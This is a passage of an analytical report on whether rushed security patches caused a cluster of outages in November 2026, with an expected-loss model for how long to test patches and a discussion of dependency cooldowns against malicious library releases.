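| Spectre microcode, January 2018 | Yes, but with no known attacks | A longer trial on many machines and processor types | Only with enough machines and time | Yes, with a large enough canary |
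| Log4j 2.15.0, December 2021 | Yes, the flaw was already public | Variations on the attack in different configurations | No | No |

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike both named staged rollout as a missing safeguard in their own reports. The conclusions about regression tests are mostly inferred from how each fault behaved, and they benefit from hindsight. A test that sends one request after flipping the kill switch is obvious now, but engineers make thousands of changes and have to guess which ones need such a test.

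Only three of the six changes were made under threat, so this kind of failure can happen without urgency. Staged rollout has the better record. It would have limited four of the failures and did limit a fifth, and it doesn't require anyone to guess the fault in advance. But it can miss failures like Log4j's, where the patched machines look healthy although the fix is incomplete. A team that relied on canaries alone would have installed 2.15.0 everywhere and considered the problem solved.

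The checks were missing at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike because nobody had required them for configuration changes. Neither company describes anyone dropping a planned test to meet a deadline. Both had a careful process for software and a much faster one for configuration. Long before the outages, they had made the configuration process fast to keep up with attackers. This raises a slightly different worry from the one about CISA's three-day deadlines. A company that responds to short deadlines by building a faster process for urgent patches may, a few years later, be using it for much of its routine work too.

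### Why postmortems can't show how often this happens

Operators write postmortems about failures, so a collection of them leaves out the hurried changes that worked. When Cloudflare responded to the React flaw, its emergency firewall rule of December 2 got a short changelog entry, while the switch-off three days later got a long public analysis. Only the switch-off would appear in a study of postmortems. Cloudflare had also used its kill switch successfully to contain several earlier incidents.

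Postmortems alone can't give a failure rate because they leave out the changes that succeeded. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes in a year and publishes a postmortem for each of the ten that fail, six of which were hurried. If 600 of the 1,000 changes were hurried, the failure rate was 1% for both hurried and unhurried changes, so hurrying made no difference. If only 100 were hurried, 6% of those failed, compared with about 0.4% of the rest, and hurrying looks more than 13 times as risky. The ten postmortems would be identical in both cases. The FCA's figures on emergency changes are more useful here because they include the changes that went well.

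Few companies publish detailed postmortems. Half the rows in the table come from Cloudflare, probably because it publishes more than others do. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), a post on a blog about software failures, calls Cloudflare's public reports the most detailed in the industry. A company also has to explain an outage that millions of people notice, whereas a hospital whose appointment system fails for an afternoon after a patch can usually fix the problem without telling anyone outside. The published cases therefore overrepresent large technology companies and sudden, widespread failures, which probably makes staged rollout look more important than it would be for a company with four servers.

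Even detailed reports can give inconsistent durations. Cloudflare's timeline for November 2025 shows the main disruption lasting about three hours, but its December plan gives two hours and ten minutes. The summary of the February 2026 outage gives a duration of six hours and seven minutes, while the timeline in the same post adds up to about five hours. These discrepancies are minor and may reflect different starting points, but anyone comparing outages by length should check the timelines.

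The harm from patches that arrive too late is no better documented. The Review Board was somewhat surprised to find that attackers had used the Log4j flaw less than many experts had predicted. It also warned that many organizations did not record such attacks and that reporting them was largely voluntary. It recommended looking into a national system for reporting cyber safety problems.

Records of near misses would help most. Each time a canary fails and the system reverses a change, the company catches a faulty change with almost no harm to its customers, and the automated rollout system already logs it. If companies published how many urgent and routine changes they stopped this way, along with the total number of each kind, outsiders could compare the two rates without waiting for another large outage.

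## Did rushed patches cause the outages of November 2026?

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control, several large banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. Officials and executives soon blamed patches that organizations had rushed to install because AI was finding so many flaws. There is good evidence that a security patch was involved in the NSA's outage. The evidence for the banks comes from anonymous sources, and there is hardly any for air traffic control or Apple. Microsoft's outage did start with a faulty fix, but Microsoft had installed it slowly, months earlier.

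People who blame "rushed patches" are usually making three claims: that a patch was involved, that the organization rushed it, and that a skipped test would have caught the fault. The first can be true without the other two. The payment company could spend a month on the new web library, run every test it has and still miss the problem with slashes in invoice numbers. It could also install a patch within an hour and skip only tests that the patch would have passed.

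### Microsoft, November 12

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, began failing at 4:20 p.m. UTC on November 12 and took almost 24 hours to recover fully. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries. Most users could not open their mailboxes, and parts of Teams, SharePoint and other services that rely on Exchange also failed.

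Microsoft has explained its outage in more detail than any other operator. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 15, traces the outage to a fix that engineers had written for the gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to Microsoft 365. The fix introduced a defect that, under certain loads, made tasks inside a Windows process queue for a lock that only one could hold at a time. The backlog used up the server's processor and memory until the server stopped responding.

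Microsoft began installing the fix in July, extended it to the whole world over several weeks and saw no problems for more than three months. Then three things coincided:

1. At 1:07 a.m. UTC on November 12, an automated system moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that Exchange uses.
2. Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of service.
3. Traffic in the United States reached its daily peak.

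When servers failed, Microsoft's software sent their users to healthy servers, which then failed under the extra load. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed those that came back. The usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers wrote a new update and took large groups of servers out of service to install it.

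The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), from November 20, keeps this explanation but attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance. The preliminary version had attributed it to an unrelated problem from the day before.

A patch was therefore involved, in the broad sense of a change that removes a flaw, but Microsoft calls it only a "fix" and doesn't say whether the flaw was a security flaw. The rollout also wasn't rushed, since it lasted several weeks. The claim about testing is better supported, although Microsoft did run load tests. It ran them on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect causes less trouble, and with a different mix of traffic. A load test on newer machines with realistic traffic might well have exposed the defect.

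Staged rollout did not help here, because the fault needed a combination of conditions that did not arise until November.

### The Federal Aviation Administration, November 13

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures across the country on November 13 after a technical problem at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the problem spread across 17 of the 22 centers that guide planes between airports. Operators canceled about 12,462 flights afterward, though the FAA says the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

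Berger and Rose (2026) report in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* that the FAA blamed an equipment problem for the ground stop, which happened during a network upgrade by its contractor L3Harris. The FAA's initial investigation found that two sites had flooded the network with data. L3Harris had been installing a new router at one of them, in El Dorado, Arkansas. Hochstein (2026), in the Surfing Complexity blog post *Incidents in the news*, gives the rate as 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

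The FAA then turned off the same function on more than 60 other routers and paused further installations. By November 15, the FAA and L3Harris were testing the routers from Arkansas and Texas with help from the FBI and the equipment makers Juniper and Cisco, according to *FAA ground stop* (Kite, 2026).

The FAA has named a router installation, not a security patch, as the likely trigger. Replacing old equipment can make a network more secure, which may be why some officials grouped this outage with the others. But the pressure to install a router doesn't come from a newly disclosed flaw or a three-day deadline. The case also shows that installing equipment in stages may not contain a failure. L3Harris seems to have been replacing routers site by site, yet trouble at two sites could disrupt most of the country because they shared a network with the other sites.

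### The banks and Apple, November 16 and 17

On Monday, November 16, some JPMorgan Chase customers had slow service, and payments through Zelle, which moves money between accounts at different US banks, were late. In a post on X that Hochstein quotes, Chase blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems" and said it had no evidence of a cyberattack.

Forlini also lists outages at Bank of America and Wells Fargo that week, but they may have come from the same fault as the one at Chase. Hanson describes the bug at Chase as spreading into delays at other large banks, and Chase's own statement mentions transactions that involved other banks. The three banks' outages therefore may not be evidence of three botched patches.

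Chase's statement does not rule out a patch as the cause, because its description would fit a bug that arrived with an update that morning as well as one that had been in the system for ten years. The statement also gives no evidence that Chase rushed anything.

Apple's services failed the next day. Toropin and Tucker (2026) report in an Associated Press story, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*, that Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare suffered full outages after what Apple called an internal update. iCloud and Apple Pay also had trouble. An internal update could be a security patch, a new feature or a changed setting, so Apple's explanation is consistent with the patch theory but isn't evidence for it.

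Hochstein also lists incidents at Workday, United Airlines, Anthropic and Marriott during the same six days. Only Workday's has a reported technical cause. Services at its disaster recovery site, which is meant to take over if the main site fails, unexpectedly wrote to the live databases.

### The NSA, November 17

NSANet, the classified network NSA employees use to communicate internally, started failing on Tuesday, November 17. In a statement quoted by Toropin and Tucker, the agency blamed "scheduled routine maintenance" and did not mention patches.

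That day, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said more specifically that security patches for a PHP vulnerability had caused outages, including at the NSA (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*). The patches were for the flaws that attackers had been using in October. Clayton said that some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

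Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that one person familiar with the situation confirmed this account, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources for it. Of the nine incidents on Hochstein's list, only this one was explicitly reported to involve patching.

It is much less clear that the NSA rushed. The PHP project released its fixes on October 21, and the outage came 27 days later. CISA's October 29 deadline had passed by then, and it almost certainly did not apply to a classified intelligence network. The agency may have patched its most exposed machines in October and reached these on a normal schedule, or it may have started late and then hurried. The word "scheduled" suggests a planned maintenance window, but a team can schedule work and still leave too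 little time to test it.

Goldstein (2026), a former Pentagon official, notes in the opinion piece *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that the NSA had urged other organizations to patch PHP immediately or go offline.

Clayton's explanation also leaves open what was wrong with the servers. If a server does not come back up after a patch, the patch may be faulty, or the restart may have exposed an older problem. For example, if an administrator changed a network setting a year ago and never saved it, the server would work until someone restarted it, and any patch that required a restart would seem to have broken it. Patching and restarting a similar server first could reveal a faulty patch, but it could reveal the unsaved setting only if that server had the same one. It is not publicly known whether the NSA tried this.

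The disruption lasted three days. Logging in strained the network more than anything else, so the NSA staggered its employees' arrivals. The strain from logins was a milder version of Microsoft's problem with returning traffic.

AI's role in the NSA outage is uncertain too. On November 18, Matishak wrote that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the PHP flaw. On December 3, Goldstein wrote that AI had helped find it, but did not say how.

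### Who blamed patches, and how did they know?

The most direct claim that rushed patches caused several outages comes from the *Washington Sun*. Its reporter, Jeff Stein, spoke to three people familiar with private talks between Congress, Wall Street executives and the NSA. They said the executives and the agency told members of Congress that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the story for The Next Web, which had not verified it.

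Bank executives and the NSA are in a good position to know. But the three people were passing on what others had told Congress, and the published summaries don't include the name of any patch, system or bank. Executives also have a reason to prefer this explanation, since an outage that happens during a defense against AI-equipped hackers sounds better than one caused by years of neglect.

Patches could have "overwhelmed" the systems even if each one was harmless. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* that a congressional official told the *Sun* organizations were pushing through more patches at once than their systems were designed for. Suppose the payment company has ten servers and needs seven to handle its traffic. If it restarts four together to install four good patches, the remaining six can't keep up. The patches would all pass regression tests,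 and the company could prevent the outage by restarting fewer servers at a time.

A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner gave Forlini a similar account, linking badly implemented patches to both the NSA outage and the banking outages. Warner is the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so his office may have heard this directly from the NSA. It may also have heard it in the same talks that the *Sun*'s sources described, in which case the two reports are not independent. Warner was more cautious in the statement that Toropin and Tucker quote, saying that the evidence so far pointed toward "legitimate efforts to secure our systems" but that "we still need to get to the bottom of these incidents".

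The public remarks by other officials and executives are less specific:

- Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told reporters in Manila that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works", The Straits Times reported. In that remark, Rubio did not name an outage.
- Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks blamed the "deluge of patches" for some of the recent outages, without saying which.
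- Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said that organizations were putting new technology on top of very old computer systems, as Tangermann reports. That describes an upgrade at least as well as a patch.
- Clayton, in a separate interview with CNBC, spoke of organizations that "patch and upgrade" their systems, treating the two as one activity.

Counting upgrades as patches makes the theory that patches caused the outages look stronger than it is. Stanciuc cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that most of the operators blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong. Someone who treats those upgrades as patches could conclude from the operators' statements alone that patches caused most of the outages. But the FAA's new router was an upgrade and Apple's internal update might have been one, and neither is known to have fixed a security flaw.

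The *Sun*'s story also spread quickly, and Forlini, Stanciuc and Tangermann all repeat it. A reader who saw all three articles might think three news organizations had confirmed it. According to Tangermann's headline, the banks and the NSA admitted that AI was responsible, but Chase had publicly blamed a software bug and the NSA had blamed routine maintenance.

### Could the outages have coincided by chance?

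Reuters, in the story carried by The Straits Times, wrote that the causes "remain unclear" but cited experts and officials who consider rapid patching a likely major factor. Clayton told a House committee on November 18 that there was no indication that the outages were related. His statement is a good reason to doubt that a single attack or bad patch caused them all, but a much weaker reason to doubt that several organizations under the same pressure each botched their own patches.

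Timing is weak evidence too. Microsoft released its monthly Windows updates on November 10, two days before the first outage, so many large organizations were probably installing patches that week. This is consistent with patches causing the outages, but investigators would often find a recent patch even if something else were the cause. If a company installs patches on four days out of five, about 80% of its outages from other causes will also fall on a patching day.

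A cluster like this one could also arise by chance, depending on how common big outages are. Suppose outages large enough to make national news happen independently, once every five days on average. The chance of five or more in a given six-day period is then about 0.8%. But a year has about 61 such periods, so the chance that at least one contains five or more outages is about 38%. If big outages happen only once every ten days, the chance for the whole year drops to about 2%.

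Nobody seems to have established the normal rate of big outages, which depends on what counts as big. In *Six Days in November*, Grech (2026) concedes that failures cluster and that "once people start counting, they count everything", but still rejects coincidence as an explanation. Marriott's sign-in trouble on November 17 might have received little attention in a quieter month. Smaller failures are also common. Goldstein cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm KPMG in which 40% of US technology leaders reported weekly disruptions due to weaknesses in their basic IT systems.

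### How strong is the evidence for each outage?

In the table, "documented" means that the operator or a named official with access to the facts has said so about that outage. "Unnamed sources" covers the *Sun*'s story and the spokesperson for Warner's office. "Inferred" means that people concluded this from the timing or from general trends.

| Outage | Was a patch involved? | Was it rushed? | Would a skipped test have caught the fault? |
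|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 12 | Documented, but not as a security patch | No, the rollout took several weeks (documented) | Microsoft ran load tests, but better ones might have caught it (inferred) |
| FAA, November 13 | Inferred; the FAA points to a router installation | Inferred | Inferred |
| Banks, November 16 | Unnamed sources; Chase named only a software bug | Unnamed sources | Inferred |
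| Apple, November 17 | Inferred; Apple named only an internal update | Inferred | Inferred |
| NSA, November 17 | Documented by Clayton | Unnamed sources | Inferred |

The evidence gets weaker from left to right. The last column is the most relevant to whether short deadlines cause outages, and it contains no documented case of a team skipping a test. Security professionals said that month that emergency patches often go in without full testing, but they were describing general practice rather than these outages.

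### Which records would settle the matter?

Each organization's change log would show what it had changed in the days before its outage and whether any of those changes fixed a security flaw. The most useful entry in Chase's log would be the date the faulty software was installed. Apple could answer the first question with one sentence about the purpose of its internal update.

To find out whether a patch was rushed, an investigator would compare the time between release and installation with the organization's usual time for similar patches. The NSA's 27 days would be slow for a company that normally patches in six days, but fast for an agency that normally takes three months to test changes to a classified network. Emails and approval records could show whether a deadline caused the rush.

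Test records would show which tests the team had planned and which it ran. If the team skipped one, engineers could run it on the old and new versions of the software. If the test passes on the old version and fails on the new one, it would have caught the fault. If it passes on both, skipping it made no difference. Engineers should also remove the patch from a copy of the system and see whether the fault disappears, because the restart, rather than the patch, may have caused the outage at the NSA.

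Researchers could use these records to explain individual outages, but not to determine whether November was unusual. For that, they would need weekly counts of patches and outages from the same organizations over 2025 and 2026, including weeks without newsworthy events.

### Who could obtain these records?

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, is the obvious body to find out whether patches caused the banks' outages. An unnamed source told Reuters that the OCC sent inquiries to lenders after the outages to assess the impact, and asked about communication with customers. The answers would not show whether a patch was involved. Bank examiners can also ask for change logs, but they usually keep what they learn confidential.

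The House hearing where Clayton spoke covered worldwide threats in general. When Hanson wrote later in November, no federal agency had published an account examining the outages together. The FAA was investigating its ground stop alongside L3Harris, the contractor whose router was under suspicion.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which wrote the government's review of Log4j, might once have investigated the outages. It has had no members since January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed them. Even before that, the board could not compel anyone to hand over records, and none of its three completed reviews dealt with an accidental outage. Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at CISA, told Hanson that software has no equivalent of the investigations that follow plane crashes.

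Two bills would create a replacement. Representatives Morgan Luttrell (R) and Ritchie Torres (D) introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 17, the day NSANet failed. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the root causes of incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. Placing the board inside CISA is a drawback for outages that involve patches, because CISA also sets the federal patch deadlines, and the board might have to decide whether its own agency's deadline had contributed to a failure.

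Senator Ed Markey's September proposal avoids that problem by calling for an independent board that can subpoena records, so a company could not decline to share its test logs. Both bills went to committee. Unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

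## When is it worth delaying a patch to test it?

A company with a new patch has to decide how long to test it before installing it. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) tried to calculate the answer and recommended installing patches 10 or 30 days after release. They reasoned that the chance of an undiscovered fault in a patch falls as other people install it and report problems, while the chance of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the flaw it fixes. The best time to install balances these two risks.

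### Where the 10 and 30 days came from

Beattie and colleagues looked up 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001 and found patches for 112. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about 18%. In a later mailing-list post, *Microsoft and Security*, Shostack, one of the researchers, put the share at about one in six and remarked that administrators remember bad patches and forget the ones that worked.

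The median time before anyone announced that a patch was bad was 17.5 days, and one case took 500. The researchers plotted the discovery of problems over time and found that the curve bent at about 10 days and again at about 30. After each of those points, an extra day of waiting brought less benefit. The researchers acknowledged that, with only 20 bad patches in the sample, the bends could be due to chance.

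They had no comparable figures for attacks. They told administrators to estimate their own chance of a break-in, and suggested waits of 10 and 30 days to those who couldn't. These waits therefore depend only on how long it took to discover bad patches, and would have been the same if attackers had been much faster.

Several of the paper's assumptions are out of date. It relied on an earlier study that found attacks peaked long after a patch came out, but AI can now turn some patches into exploits within hours. Beattie and colleagues also left out a company's own testing, which they considered expensive, but automated tests have since made much of it cheap. They didn't consider switching off a vulnerable service either, because they thought a company that could do without a service probably shouldn't be running it.

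They also assumed that other people would install patches first, and admitted in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. This assumption has held up better. Many programs now update themselves, so a new patch reaches a lot of machines within days, and people probably find obvious faults sooner than they did in 2002.

### How much does speed help against skilled attackers?

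Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) had the attack data that Beattie and colleagues lacked. For *Software Updates Strategies*, they collected public reports of about 350 campaigns between 2008 and 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. Of the 162 campaigns known to have exploited software flaws, 119 used only flaws that were already public.

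The researchers then took five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, and worked out which campaigns would have succeeded against companies that installed every new version after a fixed delay.

| Delay before updating | Share of campaigns that would have succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 22–58% |
| One month | 58–64% |
| Three months | 72–75% |
| Seven months | 86–88% |

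The results are ranges because the data give only the month of each attack and update. When both fell in the same month, the lower figure is based on the company updating first, and the higher one on the attackers striking first. Di Tizio and colleagues report that waiting a month made the odds of a break-in 4.9 times as high, but that ratio compares the lower figures. Using the higher figures, a month's delay raises the attackers' success rate only from 58% to 64%. The 14% to 33% in their abstract for immediate updating appears to be the margin of error around the 22%.

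This is good evidence against waiting for months, but it doesn't show whether a company should wait three hours or three days, since the figures for both would fall somewhere between 22% and 58%. Even on the optimistic figures, more than a fifth of the campaigns would have succeeded against a company that updated instantly.

Companies could also save effort by skipping updates. Those that updated only after a flaw in their version became public needed 44 updates over the 12 years, while those that installed every update needed about 357. If both groups took a month to install an update, they were about equally safe. Skipping the other updates gives a company more time to test the ones it needs. It would save less effort today, because AI finds so many flaws that few large updates lack a security fix.

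Other work also suggests that installation is the main source of delay. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a mathematical model in which installing patches five times faster protects more systems than technology for writing them quickly. A company deciding what to speed up should therefore look at its own installation process, including its tests.

### A simple model of the delay

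Suppose a company tests a patch for t days after its release and then installs it everywhere. Its expected loss is:

A(1 − e^(−λt)) + Bq·e^(−μt)

In the first term, which covers attacks, A is the loss from a successful attack and λ is the rate of successful attacks per day. In the second term, which covers bad patches, B is the loss from a bad patch, q is the chance that the patch is bad, and μ is the rate at which testing finds faults. If μ is 0.5 per day, testing takes an average of two days to find a fault when one exists.

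A little more testing raises the expected loss from attacks and lowers the expected loss from a bad patch. The company should stop testing when the first starts to grow faster than the second shrinks. If μ is greater than λ, that happens at:

t = ln(Bqμ/(Aλ))/(μ − λ)

If the result is negative, the company should install at once. Testing is therefore worth starting only if Bqμ is greater than Aλ.

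Suppose A = 10, B = 1 and q = 0.05, values chosen only to show how the model behaves. An attack then does ten times as much harm as a bad patch, and one patch in 20 is bad, which is close to the share of security fixes that Li and Paxson found to be damaging.

To choose a value for λ, a company can start from EPSS, a public system that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) converts that chance, P, to a daily rate of −ln(1 − P)/30. A λ of 0.0005 corresponds to a 1.5% chance over 30 days, and a λ of 0.05 to a 78% chance. EPSS covers attacks anywhere in the world, so the paper lowers the score to allow for a company's own defenses.

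| Situation | λ | μ | Best delay | Loss if installed at once | Loss at the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet flaw, slow tests | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 3.2 days | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| Active attacks, slow tests | 0.05 | 0.5 | None | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Active attacks, fast tests | 0.05 | 48 | 47 minutes | 0.050 | 0.027 |

During active attacks, waiting one day adds about 0.49 to the expected loss from attacks, nearly ten times the 0.05 that even perfect testing could save, so slow tests aren't worth running. But if the tests find a fault in half an hour on average, 47 minutes of testing cuts the expected loss by almost half. During an attack, it therefore makes sense for the payment company to drop its four-day trial with the partner bank but still run its automated tests.

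In the model, μ is close to zero while a patch sits waiting for an approval meeting, unless other users are finding faults in the meantime. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) advises organizations to identify which safeguards are critical and which are "the result of bureaucratic inertia".

Beattie and colleagues recommended in 2002 that a patch be installed when the falling risk of a bad patch equals the rising risk of an attack, but this doesn't always minimize the total expected loss, as they thought it would. In the model, with active attacks and slow tests, the two losses become equal after about 2.3 hours. Waiting until then gives an expected loss of about 0.095, nearly twice the loss from installing at once. The mistake matters less for the quiet flaw, where the losses become equal after about 2.7 days and the best delay is 3.2 days.

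The results depend heavily on how much worse an attack is than a bad patch. If an attack were 100 times as bad instead of ten, the company should install the patch at once in all three situations. Even then, tests that found a fault in three minutes on average would be worth running for about five minutes.

Real tests also miss some faults no matter how long they run, because no test covers them. If the tests can find only half of all faults, the best delay falls from 3.2 days to about 1.8 days for the quiet flaw, and from 47 minutes to about 26 minutes for the fast tests.

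### Buying time with a mitigation

A mitigation lowers λ while the tests run. Suppose attackers are active, the tests are slow, and the payment company adds a firewall rule that blocks 99% of attacks. λ falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, the same as for the quiet flaw, so testing for three days becomes worthwhile. The expected loss falls from 0.050 to 0.026, before counting any harm from the rule itself.

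The rule is also a change, so it can fail too. If it has a 2% chance of doing as much damage as a bad patch, it adds 0.020 to the expected loss. This brings the total to 0.046, hardly better than installing the patch at once. If a quick test of the rule halves that chance, the total drops to 0.036.

With these numbers, the rule must also block more than 95% of attacks before any slow testing is worthwhile. A rule that blocks 90% can still help a company with fast tests, which could then test for almost two hours and cut its expected loss from 0.027 to 0.005. But fast tests leave less loss for the rule to prevent, so if the rule adds 0.020 of expected loss itself, nearly all of that gain disappears.

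Taking the service offline stops the attacks, but the company is sure to lose business while it is down. If a bad patch would cost the company a day's business, 72 minutes offline would cost as much as installing the patch untested would on average.

A mitigation is most useful when the tests find a fault, because the company still has the vulnerable software and now has no working patch. The formula leaves out losses from attacks after the fault is found. With λ at 0.05, the expected loss from attacks exceeds the loss from the bad patch after about 2.1 days. If a corrected patch will take longer than that and no mitigation is available, the company may do better to install the faulty patch, depending on the fault. Rejecting one shop's invoices may be tolerable for a few days, but corrupting payment records would not be.

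Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, wants teams to measure their time to mitigate instead of their time to patch (Coker, 2026, *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*). He uses "mitigate" broadly, to include measures that limit the damage after a break-in, such as blocking every program that isn't on an approved list and giving each account only the access it needs. A company can set these up before anyone discovers a flaw, so they take no time in an emergency.

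Some of these measures lower A instead of λ, which also helps justify longer tests. O'Brien described a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure in which AI agents carried out every step after the initial break-in. The institute detected the attack in 19 minutes but did not begin responding for 19 hours, and it took another nine hours to contain the attack. A quicker response would probably have reduced the loss. Symantec sells products that do some of what O'Brien recommends, but the advice is consistent with the model.

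### Waiting for others to catch malicious updates

The bad patches discussed so far were mistakes, but an attacker can also take over a maintainer's account and publish a harmful version of a library. Attackers did this in September 2025 to chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the harmful versions changed cryptocurrency wallet addresses in web applications that used them. These versions were available for about two hours before the community caught them.

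Ordinary regression tests are unlikely to catch such an attack, because the library can still do its normal work. Waiting helps because security companies scan new releases and other users may notice something wrong. Developers call this wait a dependency cooldown. The programmer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025 after examining ten attacks. According to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026), eight had lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of them. After attackers compromised several Rust libraries, Willison (2026), who writes about software and AI, said cooldowns were probably the best defense for now.

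Delaying an update that fixes no security flaw leaves no known vulnerability open, so λ in the model is close to zero. The company loses only a few days' use of new features and ordinary bug fixes. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating libraries, now waits three days by default before proposing a non-security update. GitHub chose three days because malicious versions of popular packages are usually discovered within hours. It acknowledges that the wait does little against a backdoor that stays dormant longer or against a compromised build system.

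Developers often choose a seven-day delay instead. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted a cooldown before the three-day default existed. Of the general delays these projects set, 64% were seven days. Developers may have chosen that length more because of their tools than because of the risk. Warnings from automated checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and Nesbitt notes that one such checker, zizmor, flags anything under seven days by default. The study did not measure whether the delays stopped any attacks.

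#### Why security fixes need an exception

A wait that applies to every new version also delays security fixes, as *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objected soon after Woodruff's post. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* describes a company whose update tool rejects the fixed version of a library as too new, while its security checker rejects the old version for a known flaw. No update can pass the company's automated checks until the wait ends.

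That post estimates the effects of delaying patches for a service whose libraries have 25 newly disclosed flaws a year. An eight-day wait adds 175 days of exposure to known flaws each year and prevents one break-in about every 69 years. The wait is worthwhile only if each break-in it prevents would do at least as much harm as about 12,000 days of exposure. A one-day wait adds no exposure, because the post assumes the service needs a day to react to a new flaw anyway.

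The post acknowledges that its inputs are guesses, and one comparison favors its conclusion by assuming that the team installs ordinary updates once a week but fixes known flaws within a day. If the team also fixed those flaws only at its weekly update, the 12,000 would fall to about 7,800. The post also accepts that longer waits can be worthwhile for services where a break-in would be catastrophic, such as payment services.

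Letting security fixes skip the wait removes most of this drawback. Dependabot already exempts them. Hex, which manages libraries for the Elixir language, lifts the wait if the version in use has a published security warning. With other tools, users have to make the exception themselves. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows developers how to set a one-day wait and override it by hand for an urgent fix.

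Attackers could abuse the exception by labeling a malicious release as a security fix. Readers debated this in the comments on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026). One thought attackers would avoid attaching a CVE to a malicious release because the CVE would draw attention. Another pointed out that a malicious maintainer could use any mechanism that allows instant upgrades. The exception is safer if it depends on a warning from someone other than the release's publisher. A company can also compare the old and new code for changes the fix shouldn't need. For example, fixing a path traversal flaw shouldn't require contacting an unfamiliar server.

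### What the model leaves out

The formula counts only the company's own losses. If attackers steal card numbers from the payment company, shoppers and their banks bear some of the cost. Including their losses makes A larger and the best delay shorter, so a company that counts only its own losses will tend to test for too long. But customers also suffer if a bad patch stops their payments, and including that harm makes B larger and the best delay longer.

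Waiting can also shift risk onto people who install sooner. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (Paterson, 2026) argues that cooldowns make these people "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". Brockmeier reports Woodruff's reply that cooldowns rely mainly on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malicious code quickly. Paterson would prefer the central library services to hold each new release for a few days, so that scanners could check it before anyone installed it by default. The Linux distribution Debian does something similar, holding packages for 2 to 10 days before moving them from "unstable" to "testing". Woodruff agreed that this would be better, but thought instant distribution would be hard to take away from developers who are used to it. A company can avoid free-riding by running its own tests and reporting the faults it finds, which also helps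 other users.

A patch can also break many machines at once. Identical servers usually fail for the same reason, so if a patch has a 5% chance of breaking each of the payment company's ten servers, the chance of losing all ten is close to 5%. If the servers failed independently, the chance of losing four or more, enough to disrupt the service, would be only about 0.1%. B should therefore be the cost of losing the whole service, unless the company patches its servers in stages.

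Attacks are also linked, because an intruder on an unimportant machine may be able to reach a more important one, and may keep access after the company installs the patch. *VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) simulates attackers that can do both. Its results favor setting priorities by each machine's importance to the organization rather than by each flaw's severity score alone. In the formula, the A for a spare laptop should include the loss if an attacker uses it to reach the payment server.

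The calculation also simplifies by assuming a constant attack rate. Shaffer and Voicu estimated how risk declines with a flaw's age from the time 1,362 flaws took to enter the KEV catalog. If the quiet flaw's 1.5% chance of attack over 30 days follows their curve, much more of the risk falls in the first few days. Waiting 3.2 days from disclosure then gives an expected loss of about 0.049 instead of 0.026, which is barely better than installing at once. The real decline may be even steeper, because CISA can list a flaw long after the first attack.

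The attack rate may also rise while a flaw stays open. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model a growing population of attackers for each flaw. If this population grows faster than defenders can discover or patch flaws, the expected number of exploits before the patch has no upper limit. They also show that defenders can end up worse off even when AI speeds up both sides by the same proportion, because a different step in the defenders' work may become the bottleneck.

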